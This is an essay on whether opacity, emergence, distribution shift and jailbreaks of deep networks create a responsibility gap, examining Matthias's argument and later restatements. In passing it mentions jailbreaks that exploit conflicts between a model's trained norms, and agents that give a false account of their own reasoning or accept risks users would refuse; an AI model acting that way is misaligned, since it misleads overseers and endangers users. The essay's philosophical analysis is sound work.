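# Opacity, Emergent Capabilities and Unpredictability of Deep Networks in the Responsibility Gap Argument

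## The original argument and the machines it is now applied to

The responsibility gap argument in moral philosophy concludes that a machine that learns can do harm for which someone, it seems, should be responsible, although no human meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, where he wrote about elevators, a toy robot and a planetary rover. Since about 2015, other writers have restated his argument for deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers whose numerical parameters come from training rather than being set by a programmer.

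Suppose a patient emails her clinic that her new tablets make her chest tight. The clinic's spam filter, a deep network, scores the message as probable spam and quarantines it. Nobody opens it for four days, and the patient dies. Neglected medical email can have such results even without a filter. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Allan Hamilton*, a coroner found that a man would probably not have died when he did if his doctor's surgery had properly scrutinized his emailed query and followed it up. The fault was easy to locate in that case because the surgery had no system for tracking such messages.

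It is harder to say who is responsible for the death when the filter is involved. The developer (the company that trained it) never wrote a rule against messages about tablets, and its engineers may be unable to explain the score it gave this one. The deployer (the clinic that put it into service) bought a product with a good record. The nurse who uses the mailbox never saw the message.

### Matthias's argument

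On Matthias's account, ordinary machines raise no such puzzle. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who knows this takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Matthias also allows for accidents that are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society bears the cost.

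Learning machines, he thought, fit none of these patterns. In premise form the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over its behavior and the consequences.
2. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while it is in use, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore lose both the knowledge and the control, and human supervision often cannot restore them.
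4. So for some of the harm that such machines do, no human being is justly responsible.
5. Society must either give up the machines or give up attributing responsibility in the usual way, and giving up the machines is not realistic.

Matthias discussed four machines. The first was a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, notes how hard the crossing was, and later uses these records to steer. The second was an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The third was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, and the fourth was an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that teaches itself to gallop and runs into a child.

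The rover, the elevator and the dog all keep learning in use, as premise 2 requires. The cancer program fits less well. Its makers knew that it would sometimes find cancer in healthy people, and they had tuned it that way so that it would seldom miss a real case. Matthias excuses the programmer because he did his best and the machine's limitations were clear beforehand, not because he was ignorant of what it might do. In a footnote on the elevator, Matthias also grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a separate point. Much of the later dispute is about whether it is separate.

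Neural networks also matter to the argument because they are opaque. Older "expert systems" stored their knowledge as written rules, which an engineer could inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of connection strengths. Matthias called it a black box because engineers can try test inputs and watch the outputs, but cannot read off what the network contains or see what is missing from it. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, made matters worse when it took place in the working environment. Such a machine has to make mistakes as it explores, so its maker has to permit errors instead of removing them.

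### The two conditions

The knowledge condition requires that a responsible person knew, or should have known, what her action might cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On the usual view, he loses that excuse if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign, because ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is at fault for it. Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that the action could cause an event of exactly the kind that occurred, here Mary's broken arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general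 belief, such as that someone might get hurt.

The control condition requires that a responsible person could have influenced or prevented the outcome. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add the same proviso, that lack of control excuses only those who are not at fault for lacking it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and attributes the gap to developers, deployers and users lacking complete control over them. Matthias required only sufficient control, which is a much weaker condition. People can be held responsible without complete control, as dog owners are for what their dogs do.

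Lang and colleagues describe a doctor who meets only one of the two conditions. A radiologist suspects that a tumor is malignant, but an AI system, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. The radiologist had control in the plainest sense, since he could have ordered the biopsy anyway, but he had no good reason to think that the system was wrong this time.

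It can be hard to hold any one person responsible for harm caused by a machine, even when the machine does not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Therac-25 ran on conventional software, so a responsibility gap specific to deep networks must come from something other than the number of people involved.

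### How a deep network is trained and how it produces output

A deep network is a long chain of arithmetic. An email or an X-ray enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the results on. The last layer produces the output, such as the probability that the email is spam.

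Developers start with random parameters, so an untrained filter merely guesses. They feed in a batch of examples, perhaps a few hundred emails that people have already labeled, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each parameter slightly that way:

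new value = old value − η × (∂L/∂θ)

Here θ is the parameter, L is the loss on the batch, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this batch after batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. A large model has billions of parameters, and nobody chooses any of their final values. Those values also depend on chance, since training on the same data in a different order usually produces a different network.

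Developers test a network after training it. Lang and colleagues describe a Google network for breast cancer screening that learned from 91,000 mammograms with known diagnoses. The modelers then gave it new images and compared its false alarms and missed cancers with those of human radiologists. Such a test shows how often the network errs, but not why it labels a particular image as it does.

Language models add a further step, because their output usually involves chance. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. In use, the model assigns a score to every token that might come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts again. The standard formula is

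pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and T, the "temperature", sets how much chance enters. With three candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The same question can therefore get a sound answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. A developer can largely remove this variation by always taking the top-scoring token, so the randomness is a design choice.

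Most current models do not keep learning after release, so premise 2 as Matthias wrote it does not hold for them. For these models, the argument depends instead on their opacity (even experts cannot say why a system gives a particular output) and their unpredictability. Spam filters are a partial exception. Somanchi (2015) explained on Google's Gmail blog that users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" keep training Gmail's filters, which by then included a neural network.

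### Three senses of "unforeseeable"

In his abstract, Matthias describes the maker as "in principle not capable of predicting" the machine's behavior. His conclusion is looser, saying that supervision can be impossible either in principle or merely for economic reasons. Later readers disagree about his claim. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) attributes to him the view that prediction is impossible in principle, while Lang and colleagues read him as saying that learning systems make prediction very difficult and only sometimes impossible. A limit in principle is one that no improvement in tools or effort could remove, while a limit in practice holds with present tools and effort. The claim that nobody could have foreseen a machine's behavior may mean three things, some of which are limits in principle and others limits in practice.

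It may mean that nobody could have foreseen it, with any amount of information and computing power. This is false for a filter with fixed parameters and a message already in hand, because anyone with a copy of the filter can run the message through it and read the score. But nobody has a list of all the messages people will send. A truly random draw from a language model would also be unforeseeable in this sense, though its probability could be foreseen.

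Calling a network's behavior unpredictable in principle may also mean that no human mind could have foreseen it. That is true, since nobody can follow billions of multiplications, but engineers also use instruments rather than mental arithmetic to work out the load on a bridge. The limits of the unaided mind are a limit in principle only if responsibility requires an understanding that a person can grasp, and not just a reliable forecast.

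The remaining sense is that developers could not have foreseen it with the tools they had. This is a practical limit that depends on the tools available at the time.

It seems that either a practical limit or a limit in principle could excuse a developer, since in both cases she could not have known. If the limit is practical, her critics can still ask why she did not build better tools or test for longer earlier on, but if it is a limit in principle, they can object only to her decision to release the system at all. The kind of limit also affects how long a gap would last. In 2023 Matthias told The Irish Times, in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, that the gap was widening into an "abyss" because people were bringing more and more AI into their lives that works in ways they cannot predict. If the limit is practical, better tools could narrow the gap again.

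### Two kinds of foresight

Foresight of a kind of harm means knowing that harms of that type will occur at some rate, without knowing when or to whom. Foresight of a particular harm also requires knowing that a specific output will do specific damage on a specific occasion. Organizations that run email filters can have the first without the second. Somanchi put the share of wanted mail that lands in the spam folder at under 0.05%. Google (2023) reported that a new way of encoding text had cut the filter's rate of false alarms by 19.4%. Penn Medicine's *Microsoft Outlook and Email Protection Changes* warned staff that a new filter might quarantine time-sensitive messages while it was still learning, and listed the likely senders. UNMC's *Updates made to user digest spam filtering* told a medical center's staff that mail is now quarantined if its probability of being spam is more than 25%,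 down from 50%. A lower threshold stops more spam but also more wanted mail, so the deployer has chosen between two kinds of error. None of these organizations could have predicted which wanted message would be filtered out next.

Matthias thought that knowing a learning machine's error rate does not satisfy the knowledge condition. In a footnote, he concedes that such a machine can be predicted statistically, for example that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this figure does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that when a system has built-in randomness, a party is culpable for choosing the distribution rather than for the single output drawn from it, and that the degree of blame depends on what the party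 knew, or should have known, about the rare bad cases. Lang and colleagues are closer to Matthias. They describe an "anticipatory gap" when a diagnostic tool's margin of error is known but nobody can tell when, where or for whom an error will occur.

Matthias draws his conclusion too quickly in the footnote. Ordinary brakes also have failure rates, and their maker cannot guarantee that they won't fail, yet Matthias holds the maker responsible. He could answer that a failed brake departs from its specification, whereas a learning machine errs while working as designed. But someone who designs a machine knowing that it will err seems to have more foresight of harm than the brake maker.

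Still, knowing the error rate does not settle who is to blame. If a diagnostic system is right 97.5% of the time and the profession accepts that margin, one may conclude that nobody did wrong and that the misdiagnosed patient was unlucky. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes the accepted standard is morally good enough. Knowing the rate does support holding someone to account for the decision to release the system. Whether that person is also responsible for a particular patient's death depends on how exact their foresight had to be, a question on which Zimmerman and Fischer disagree.

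### What evidence can decide

Conceptual analysis can show whether a person who does not understand a network must also be ignorant of what she is doing when she releases it, but it does not provide failure rates. Only a mathematical proof can conclusively establish a limit in principle. Such a proof applies only to the machines and questions that match its assumptions, and a proof that no method works for every possible program does not rule out one that works for a particular program.

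Experiments and records mostly concern limits in practice. If researchers fail to forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones, a better measure may still succeed later. Statistics on a model's outputs let people foresee a kind of harm but not the particular harm. Field records show what went wrong after release and sometimes who had warning of it, though hindsight makes many accidents look foreseeable. In adversarial testing, where people try to make a system misbehave, one successful attack proves that control was incomplete, but even a hundred failed attacks are only weak evidence that it was complete. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. A success disproves the claim that nobody can understand how the network works inside, at least for that network and that behavior, but a failure may only reflect the tools available at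 the time.

Court rulings and surveys are evidence of how people assign responsibility, not of whether they do so justly. Some laws make a company pay for harm without a finding of fault, so a judgment against a developer does not necessarily mean the developer could have foreseen the harm.

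## How the argument was restated for deep learning after 2015

Since most deep networks stop learning before release, writers who wanted to apply Matthias's conclusion to them had to replace his premise about learning in use. They have relied on four claims:

- Opacity: nobody can say why a network gives the outputs it gives.
- Emergence: larger models have abilities that their developers could not predict from smaller ones.
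- Distribution shift: in use, a network meets data unlike the data its developers trained and tested it on.
- Jailbreaks: people can craft inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Authors often combine these claims and do not always say whether they mean that no one had enough knowledge or that no one had enough control.

### From learning to opacity

The restatement began with opacity. *The ethics of algorithms*, a 2016 survey by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, sorted the ethical problems of algorithms into six concerns. Three were about the evidence that algorithms produce, which can be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. Two were about effects, namely unfair outcomes and changes in how people understand the world. The sixth was traceability, the difficulty of finding both the cause of a harm and the person responsible for it. "Inscrutable evidence"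 is another term for opacity, and it bears mainly on the knowledge condition.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) cite that survey to say that worries about a responsibility gap now come mostly from the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of AI systems, not only from their ability to learn. They also argue that there are several gaps, because "responsibility" has several meanings.

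A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car. One company builds it, another supplies the software, a third supplies the machine learning, and other drivers supply data, while public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Any of these parties may contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the gap to the number of parties, the unpredictability of a system that changes with new data, and opacity. This is the gap Matthias described, but they deny that learning machines created it, because bureaucracies and corporations had produced it long before.

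A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on a deep network may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis. The main cause is opacity, though companies make it worse by keeping their systems secret. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Its causes are largely organizational. Discretion has moved from the case officer who met the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work no public body examines.

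The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her responsibility. Soldiers may know the law that governs a new weapon but lack the training to use it lawfully, or the courage to resist pressure from their superiors.

Of these gaps, only the culpability gap depends on the knowledge and control conditions, and opacity is just one of its causes. The manager's attitude does not depend on the network's depth, and an agency can hide a program of simple written rules as easily as a deep network. Opacity matters most for moral accountability, where the argument does not rely on any claim about foresight. Even if the doctor knows exactly how often the system errs, she cannot explain today's diagnosis. The claim that opacity creates a responsibility gap may therefore be true of moral accountability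 but false of culpability.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that culpability gaps are neither new nor troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, namely that anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI comparable to the one engineers have for bridges. The reply seems fair as a description of a young technology. It also makes the gap a practical one that could close as standards develop.

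### Black-box medicine

Lang and colleagues argue almost entirely from opacity. Besides the anticipatory gap (nobody can tell which patients a known error rate will affect), they find three others in the case of the radiologist who defers to a machine. He cannot explain how the machine reached its conclusion (an explanatory gap), nobody clearly has to answer for the death afterwards (a retrospective accountability gap), and nobody can make sure that the same mistake will not happen again (a corrective gap). They reason that a person ought to do something only if she can. Doctors ordinarily ought to anticipate, explain, account for and correct their errors, but a black box may make all of this impossible.

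The corrective gap connects an argument from opacity to the control condition. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* makes the same connection with the example of a doctor who does not know how an AI system arrived at a cancer diagnosis, and so does not know how anyone could have prevented or rectified its mistake. But the inference is weaker than it looks. Lang and colleagues themselves ask developers to use a system's errors to readjust its parameters and improve its accuracy. Developers can do this without understanding the network, since training never required them to understand it. Their control is still only partial, because they cannot guarantee a correct diagnosis for the next similar patient.

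Lang and colleagues consider two ways of denying that any gap exists. Ezio Di Nucci traces responsibility to whoever delegated the task. If a hospital lets a computer draw lots for scarce resources, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts. Lang and colleagues reply that the hospital had already decided to leave the matter to chance and used the computer only to save labor, whereas the radiologist used the machine to work out what to believe. Alex London argues that medicine was already opaque. Doctors often judge by an overall impression they cannot explain, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing how the drugs work. Lang and colleagues think this points to a possible double standard but does not show that either kind of opacity is harmless.

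Lang and colleagues use Holly Smith's idea of a "benighting act", by which a person culpably worsens her own knowledge. A hospital chooses a kind of ignorance whether it adopts a black box and gives up some insight into the reasons for its diagnoses, or refuses the tool and misses whatever it would have caught. They conclude that doctors and developers are not to blame for the machine's outputs, but that they did choose to be in this position and should voluntarily accept responsibility for the results. Developers would take responsibility for the anticipatory and corrective gaps, and hospitals and their staff for the other two. The radiologist, for instance, would apologize for the harm his reliance on the machine had caused.

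They describe the gaps as foreseen but unintended consequences of using the tool, and add that everyone involved knows, or should know, its margin of error. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the knowledge condition fails, unless that condition requires foreseeing the particular harm.

### Language models and agents

Recent papers on language models mostly adopt the premise of opacity and add chance to it. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) discuss people who consult chatbots about health, money and relationships. They argue that it is practically impossible to say exactly why a model produced particular words in response to a prompt, and that responsibility is therefore spread thinly across designers, service providers, regulators and the user. But they also describe hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, as a direct consequence of how the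 models work, because a model has to produce a likely continuation even where its training data offer little support. If they are right, designers can expect models to hallucinate.

The argument in this literature seldom relies on emergence in the strict sense, an ability that appears with scale. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) comes closest. It discusses agents that break into computer systems, ideally to find weaknesses before criminals do. The makers of such tools usually build them around another company's language model. Existing tools improved sharply when a new generation of models came out around November 2025, and the reported success rate of one tool, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25. A toolmaker who had tested only with the older models would have badly misjudged what the tool could do. This is a real gap in the toolmaker's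 knowledge, but after one such jump a toolmaker has good reason to expect another.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that agents undermine both conditions. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, which may include recruiting other agents. The agent's behavior can also drift as its interactions accumulate, which is a form of distribution shift and comes close to Matthias's original premise. They add that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it, while the user knows the use but perhaps not the limitations. Between them, deployers adapt the model to a specific task, often with less technical skill than the developer. Much of the missing knowledge therefore exists, but commercial secrecy keeps it from the people who need it. Disclosure would help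 with that, but not with risks that nobody has noticed or that arise only when one company's product interacts with another's.

Other arguments are about control alone. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, gives the fullest version of the premise about jailbreaks, though his subject is misuse rather than responsibility gaps. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and attackers exploit the conflicts. Millière argues that current training methods produce only shallow habits, so models remain vulnerable to such attacks. Developers have even less control over agents, because they do not write everything an agent acts on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists the system's standing instructions, the user's prompt, the model's own text, other agents and sensor data among the influences on an agent's behavior.

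Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, finds a "proxy-control paradox" in avatars that speak for a real person. To get the result they want, the person has to give up control over the process that produces it. This argument doesn't need any of the four premises. Someone who hires a ghostwriter is in much the same position, except that a ghostwriter can be responsible for what they write.

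*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) bases its argument on speech acts rather than on the knowledge or control condition. When a speaker asserts or promises something, the listener becomes entitled to hold the speaker to it. A chatbot produces sentences of the same form, and Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for its company does not settle who is bound by them. The same question would arise with a perfectly predictable chatbot, so better forecasts and tools for interpreting networks would not answer it.

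*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that responsibility for agents is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. It asks whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered it, the deploying organization or the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer should answer for the damage. But engineers might be able to build what it finds missing, such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, think that agents often only seem to create a responsibility gap, because they act within collaborations that people have set up. A developer who decides how much supervision to expect of users also decides how responsibility is divided. They note that Google readily accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus.

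### Søgaard and Stamatiou's dilemma

The most ambitious restatement tries to derive unforeseeability from the way networks are trained. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, imagine a spam filter that catches an email with the positive HIV test of someone's only child. The parent never starts treatment, and the child dies. They assume that a person is responsible for an event only if it was foreseeable to her, and they call an event foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability in the circumstances. They then set out five facts:

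- f1: Training begins from random parameters.
- f2: The training program shows the network random batches of data and adjusts the parameters after each batch.
- f3: Training does not arrive at the best possible parameters, the "global optimum".
- f4: For some networks, the number of "local optima" (settings that no small change would improve) grows exponentially with the number of parameters.
- f5: The data that the network meets in use are open-ended and drift over time.

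A finished network is one of perhaps billions that training might have produced, and it is too complex for anyone to understand. According to the argument, this makes the network's outputs unforeseeable in a deep sense, and nobody can sort the foreseeable ones from the rest. The argument combines opacity with distribution shift. Its main claim is that developers lack the knowledge responsibility requires, and a further claim is that a developer who cannot foresee the outputs has little control over them.

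We usually blame a developer for negligence when she failed to prevent a harm that she could have foreseen. If nobody can tell which harms those were, she must be responsible for all of the network's outputs or for none. The argument for "all", which Søgaard and Stamatiou call the Flipside Argument, is that developers take money and credit for everything the network does well, so they should take the blame for what it does badly. The arguments for "none" are the network's complexity, the developer's limited control over its use, and the unforeseeability of its outputs. Søgaard and Stamatiou do not think that better professional standards would help, and they cite a theorem on language-model guardrails as showing that some chance of harm always remains.

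Their central thought experiment adapts one by the philosopher Alfred Mele. In Mele's story Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, creates a human zygote so that the person who grows from it, Ernie, will bring about a certain event 30 years later. Many people feel that Diana is to blame for the event and Ernie is not. In the Digital Zygote, Diana is an ordinary programmer. She trains a network with 80 billion parameters in the hope that it will one day cause the event, and 30 years later it does. Søgaard and Stamatiou reconstruct the case against her as follows:

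1. Diana can compute the probabilities of the network's possible outputs.
2. She intends the network to bring about the event.
3. Someone with that intention and that ability is capable of bringing about the event.
4. So she is responsible for it.

They say that, given f1 to f5, no real programmer satisfies the first step. Without that step, the argument no longer proves that Diana is responsible, though she still could be. A developer who meant no harm could have acted otherwise only by not training the network or not releasing it.

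#### Does random training make outputs unforeseeable?

Facts f1 to f4 concern how training produces a network, so they leave open what anyone can learn about the network afterwards. Similarly, a dealer who shuffles a deck cannot predict the order of the cards, but he can turn them over afterwards and look.

Suppose a developer tests a finished filter on 100,000 wanted messages, and it quarantines 50 of them. Her estimate of the rate of false alarms is p = 0.05%. If the messages are independent and drawn from the same source as those the filter will meet in use, the standard error of that estimate is

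√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0005 × 0.9995/100,000) ≈ 0.007%

so the true rate probably lies between about 0.036% and 0.064%. Nothing in this calculation depends on how training found the parameters. It would come out the same if there were one local optimum or a billion. It does depend on the test messages resembling the later ones, and f5 denies that they always will. So f5 has to carry nearly the whole argument, and drift is a matter of degree that a developer can watch for.

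The definition of "foreseeable" is also too narrow. If an event is foreseeable only when most people would give it a high probability, then no rare harm is foreseeable. The chance that a drunk driver will kill someone on a given trip is small, but he could hardly defend himself by saying that the death was unlikely. To be responsible for a harm, a person needs to foresee only that it might well result, or that it is more likely than it should be.

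Developers can also roughly sort outputs by how predictable they are. The developer of a spam filter can be fairly sure that it will pass a message nearly identical to thousands of wanted messages in its training data, but should be much less sure how it will handle messages in a language that the data barely covered. Søgaard and Stamatiou partly concede this when they allow, in discussing negligence, that foreseeability may be an empirical question for each case. If it is, the choice between "all" and "none" no longer follows.

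They also list a third answer, that the developer may be responsible for letting the network's outputs affect people but not for the outputs themselves. They consider this even harsher than full responsibility, because it would allow blame even if no harm occurred. But we already blame reckless drivers who hit nobody, so the harshness does not seem a reason to reject this answer.

The first step of the Digital Zygote argument requires too much of Diana. She could estimate the probability of the event by running the network on many likely inputs, without computing everything it might do. If she wants the event to happen, she may not even need an estimate. Someone who leaves a bomb with an unreliable fuse in a station, hoping it will go off, is responsible if it does. The more troubling case is a well-meaning developer whose network does harm after a month of satisfied users, and we can learn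 little about her from the story of a programmer who wants the harm.

Søgaard and Stamatiou suggest that we might instead ask the more practical question of which agent is "p-responsible" for an event. An agent is p-responsible if restraining it is the most effective way to prevent the event. For spam filters, this would usually mean taking a bad one off the market or requiring networks to pass risk tests before sale. The proposal is sensible, but it fits badly with the rest of the paper. If such tests can estimate a network's risks, its developer can estimate them too, and so has some foresight after all.

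### Are people any easier to foresee?

Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that all five facts also hold for human beings. People start from a random genetic endowment and meet experiences in an unpredictable order. Nobody thinks they end up in the best possible state, and there are very many states they might be in. Their actions depend on some 80 billion interacting parts, presumably neurons. If anything, they say, people are more opaque than networks, because anyone with access to a network can print out every number in it. So either unforeseeability excuses nobody for what networks do, or it excuses everyone for everything, and technology has not added a gap in either case.

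Søgaard and Stamatiou's comparison gives a reason to doubt their own inference about networks. All five facts hold for the nurse who reads the clinic's mailbox, yet the clinic can predict with great confidence that she will not throw away a message about chest pain. The five facts therefore do not make a thing unpredictable.

Deep networks may still be harder to predict than nurses. People can predict one another without calculating what neurons will do because they have similar bodies and needs, grew up among other people, learned what counts as an emergency, and can ask themselves what they would do in the other's place. This experience does not carry over reliably to a deep network. A filter may catch very subtle spam and then quarantine a message that any person would have recognized as urgent. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about agents and employees. An agent may confuse correlation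 with cause, accept risks that its user would refuse, or give a false account of its own reasoning.

Networks are easier to predict than people in other respects. A clinic can run a copy of its filter on a million old messages overnight and count the mistakes, but it can't test a nurse this way. People may well know more about how a network handles common situations, and how often it makes mistakes, than they know about a new colleague, but they probably know less about how it will handle strange situations. Which of these matters more will vary from one system to the next, and facts about training can't settle it.

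Even if people and networks were equally unpredictable, the nurse, unlike a network, could be held responsible for doing something that nobody could have foreseen. Søgaard and Stamatiou compare a developer to a parent, who does not take full responsibility for what a child does later in life. But a parent's responsibility ends largely because the grown child becomes responsible, and nothing takes over responsibility from the developer in this way when she releases a filter.

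Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, draw on the cognitive sciences to reach a related conclusion. They call the knowledge and control conditions a "red herring", because the evidence shows that people also have limited insight into and control over their own actions. They accept that AI can make both problems worse. Their objection is good against anyone who demands complete knowledge and control, but weaker against Matthias, who asked only for enough of each. People can lack perfect self-knowledge and still know more about their own actions than a developer knows about a network's next output.

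### Kiener's lorry driver

One could also drop the two conditions and ask what responsibility remains. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), accepts that the best-performing AI systems, such as deep networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but argues that when these systems cause harm, there are too many responsible people rather than too few.

His model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He was not negligent, and he could not have foreseen the accident. Still, it would be callous of him to shrug and say that it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. On his account it is enough that

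1. the person caused the harm or contributed to it, and
2. she had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

Fault is not required. The term "strict" comes from strict liability in law, but the driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took proper care.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who does not take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Similarly, a driver who was obliged to guard against hitting people but hits someone anyway has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reaction to the driver, not as a proof.

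With AI, a great many people meet the two conditions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up on a clear road but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because answerability does not shrink as more people share it. The testers, regulators and managers who contributed are answerable too. In practice, society cannot question all of them, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

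Kiener accepts everything Matthias needed for a gap in blame, including that perhaps nobody foresaw or controlled the outcome. But he takes responsibility to mean owing an answer rather than deserving blame. On this view, the culpability gap described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci may remain, but their moral accountability gap is smaller than they feared. Kiener does not think an answer has to include a technical explanation. It can be enough for a radiologist to say "I did my best, but I failed," even if he does not understand the machine.

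Critics may reply that this is not responsibility, or that people want more than an answer. Kiener says that anyone who still sees a gap has to explain what blame would add once people reliably answered for the harm they had caused. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already given part of an explanation. They worry that people who can always avoid blame will try less hard to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Kiener thinks that answerability would also encourage people to take care, and he would still blame those whose answers reveal a fault. Answerability may encourage care, but he offers no evidence that it would.

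Kiener's second condition also reintroduces a little foresight, because nobody can be obliged to guard against a type of harm that nobody could have thought of. He speaks of the risks normally associated with an activity, and hitting pedestrians is a normal risk of driving. One of his opening examples is less clear. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. If the type of harm is "dangerous advice to a child", Alexa's makers surely had to guard against it, but if it is "a dare involving a plug and a penny", probably nobody had thought of it. If the harm is described broadly enough, someone will nearly always be answerable for it. The hard case for Kiener would be a new ability that allowed a new type of harm, and judging whether deep networks produce such abilities depends on the evidence about emergence.

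### What each premise requires

Each premise supports the conclusion only if something further is true, and different kinds of evidence bear on it.

| Premise | Condition in doubt | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Knowledge; also control, if people cannot correct what they do not understand | A developer must know why a network gives its outputs in order to know what releasing it may cause, and she could not have obtained an explanation | Conceptual analysis; interpretability experiments |
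| Emergence | Knowledge | The harmful ability appears only in larger models, and developers could neither predict it from smaller ones nor find it by testing before release | Scaling experiments |
| Distribution shift | Knowledge; also control after release | Conditions in use differ from those in training in ways that nobody could reasonably expect or notice in time | Output statistics; field records |
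| Jailbreaks | Control | Some input always gets past the developer's safeguards, and the developer has no other way to prevent or limit the harm | Mathematical proof; adversarial testing |

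## Whether failing to understand a network means not knowing what one does

Writers who argue from opacity usually conclude that the knowledge condition fails, because nobody who releases or uses a deep network really knows what she is doing. Whether this follows depends on what kind of ignorance opacity causes, and on how much a person must know about a tool to be responsible for using it.

### Definitions of opacity

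The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether she is justified in relying on the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Both definitions are relative to a person. For example, a student may need to see a step in a proof that her teacher finds too trivial to mention.

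In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif takes "essentially" to mean that real people, with the limits they actually have, have no realistic way around the opacity. He warns against reading it as a claim about every possible world, though the word does suggest a limit in principle. His reading fits Humphreys, who argued that no group of humans could in practice reproduce the computations in most simulations, and who dismissed as fantasy the reply that an infinitely fast computer could. Humphreys also thought that this kind of opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that computers now solve numerically.

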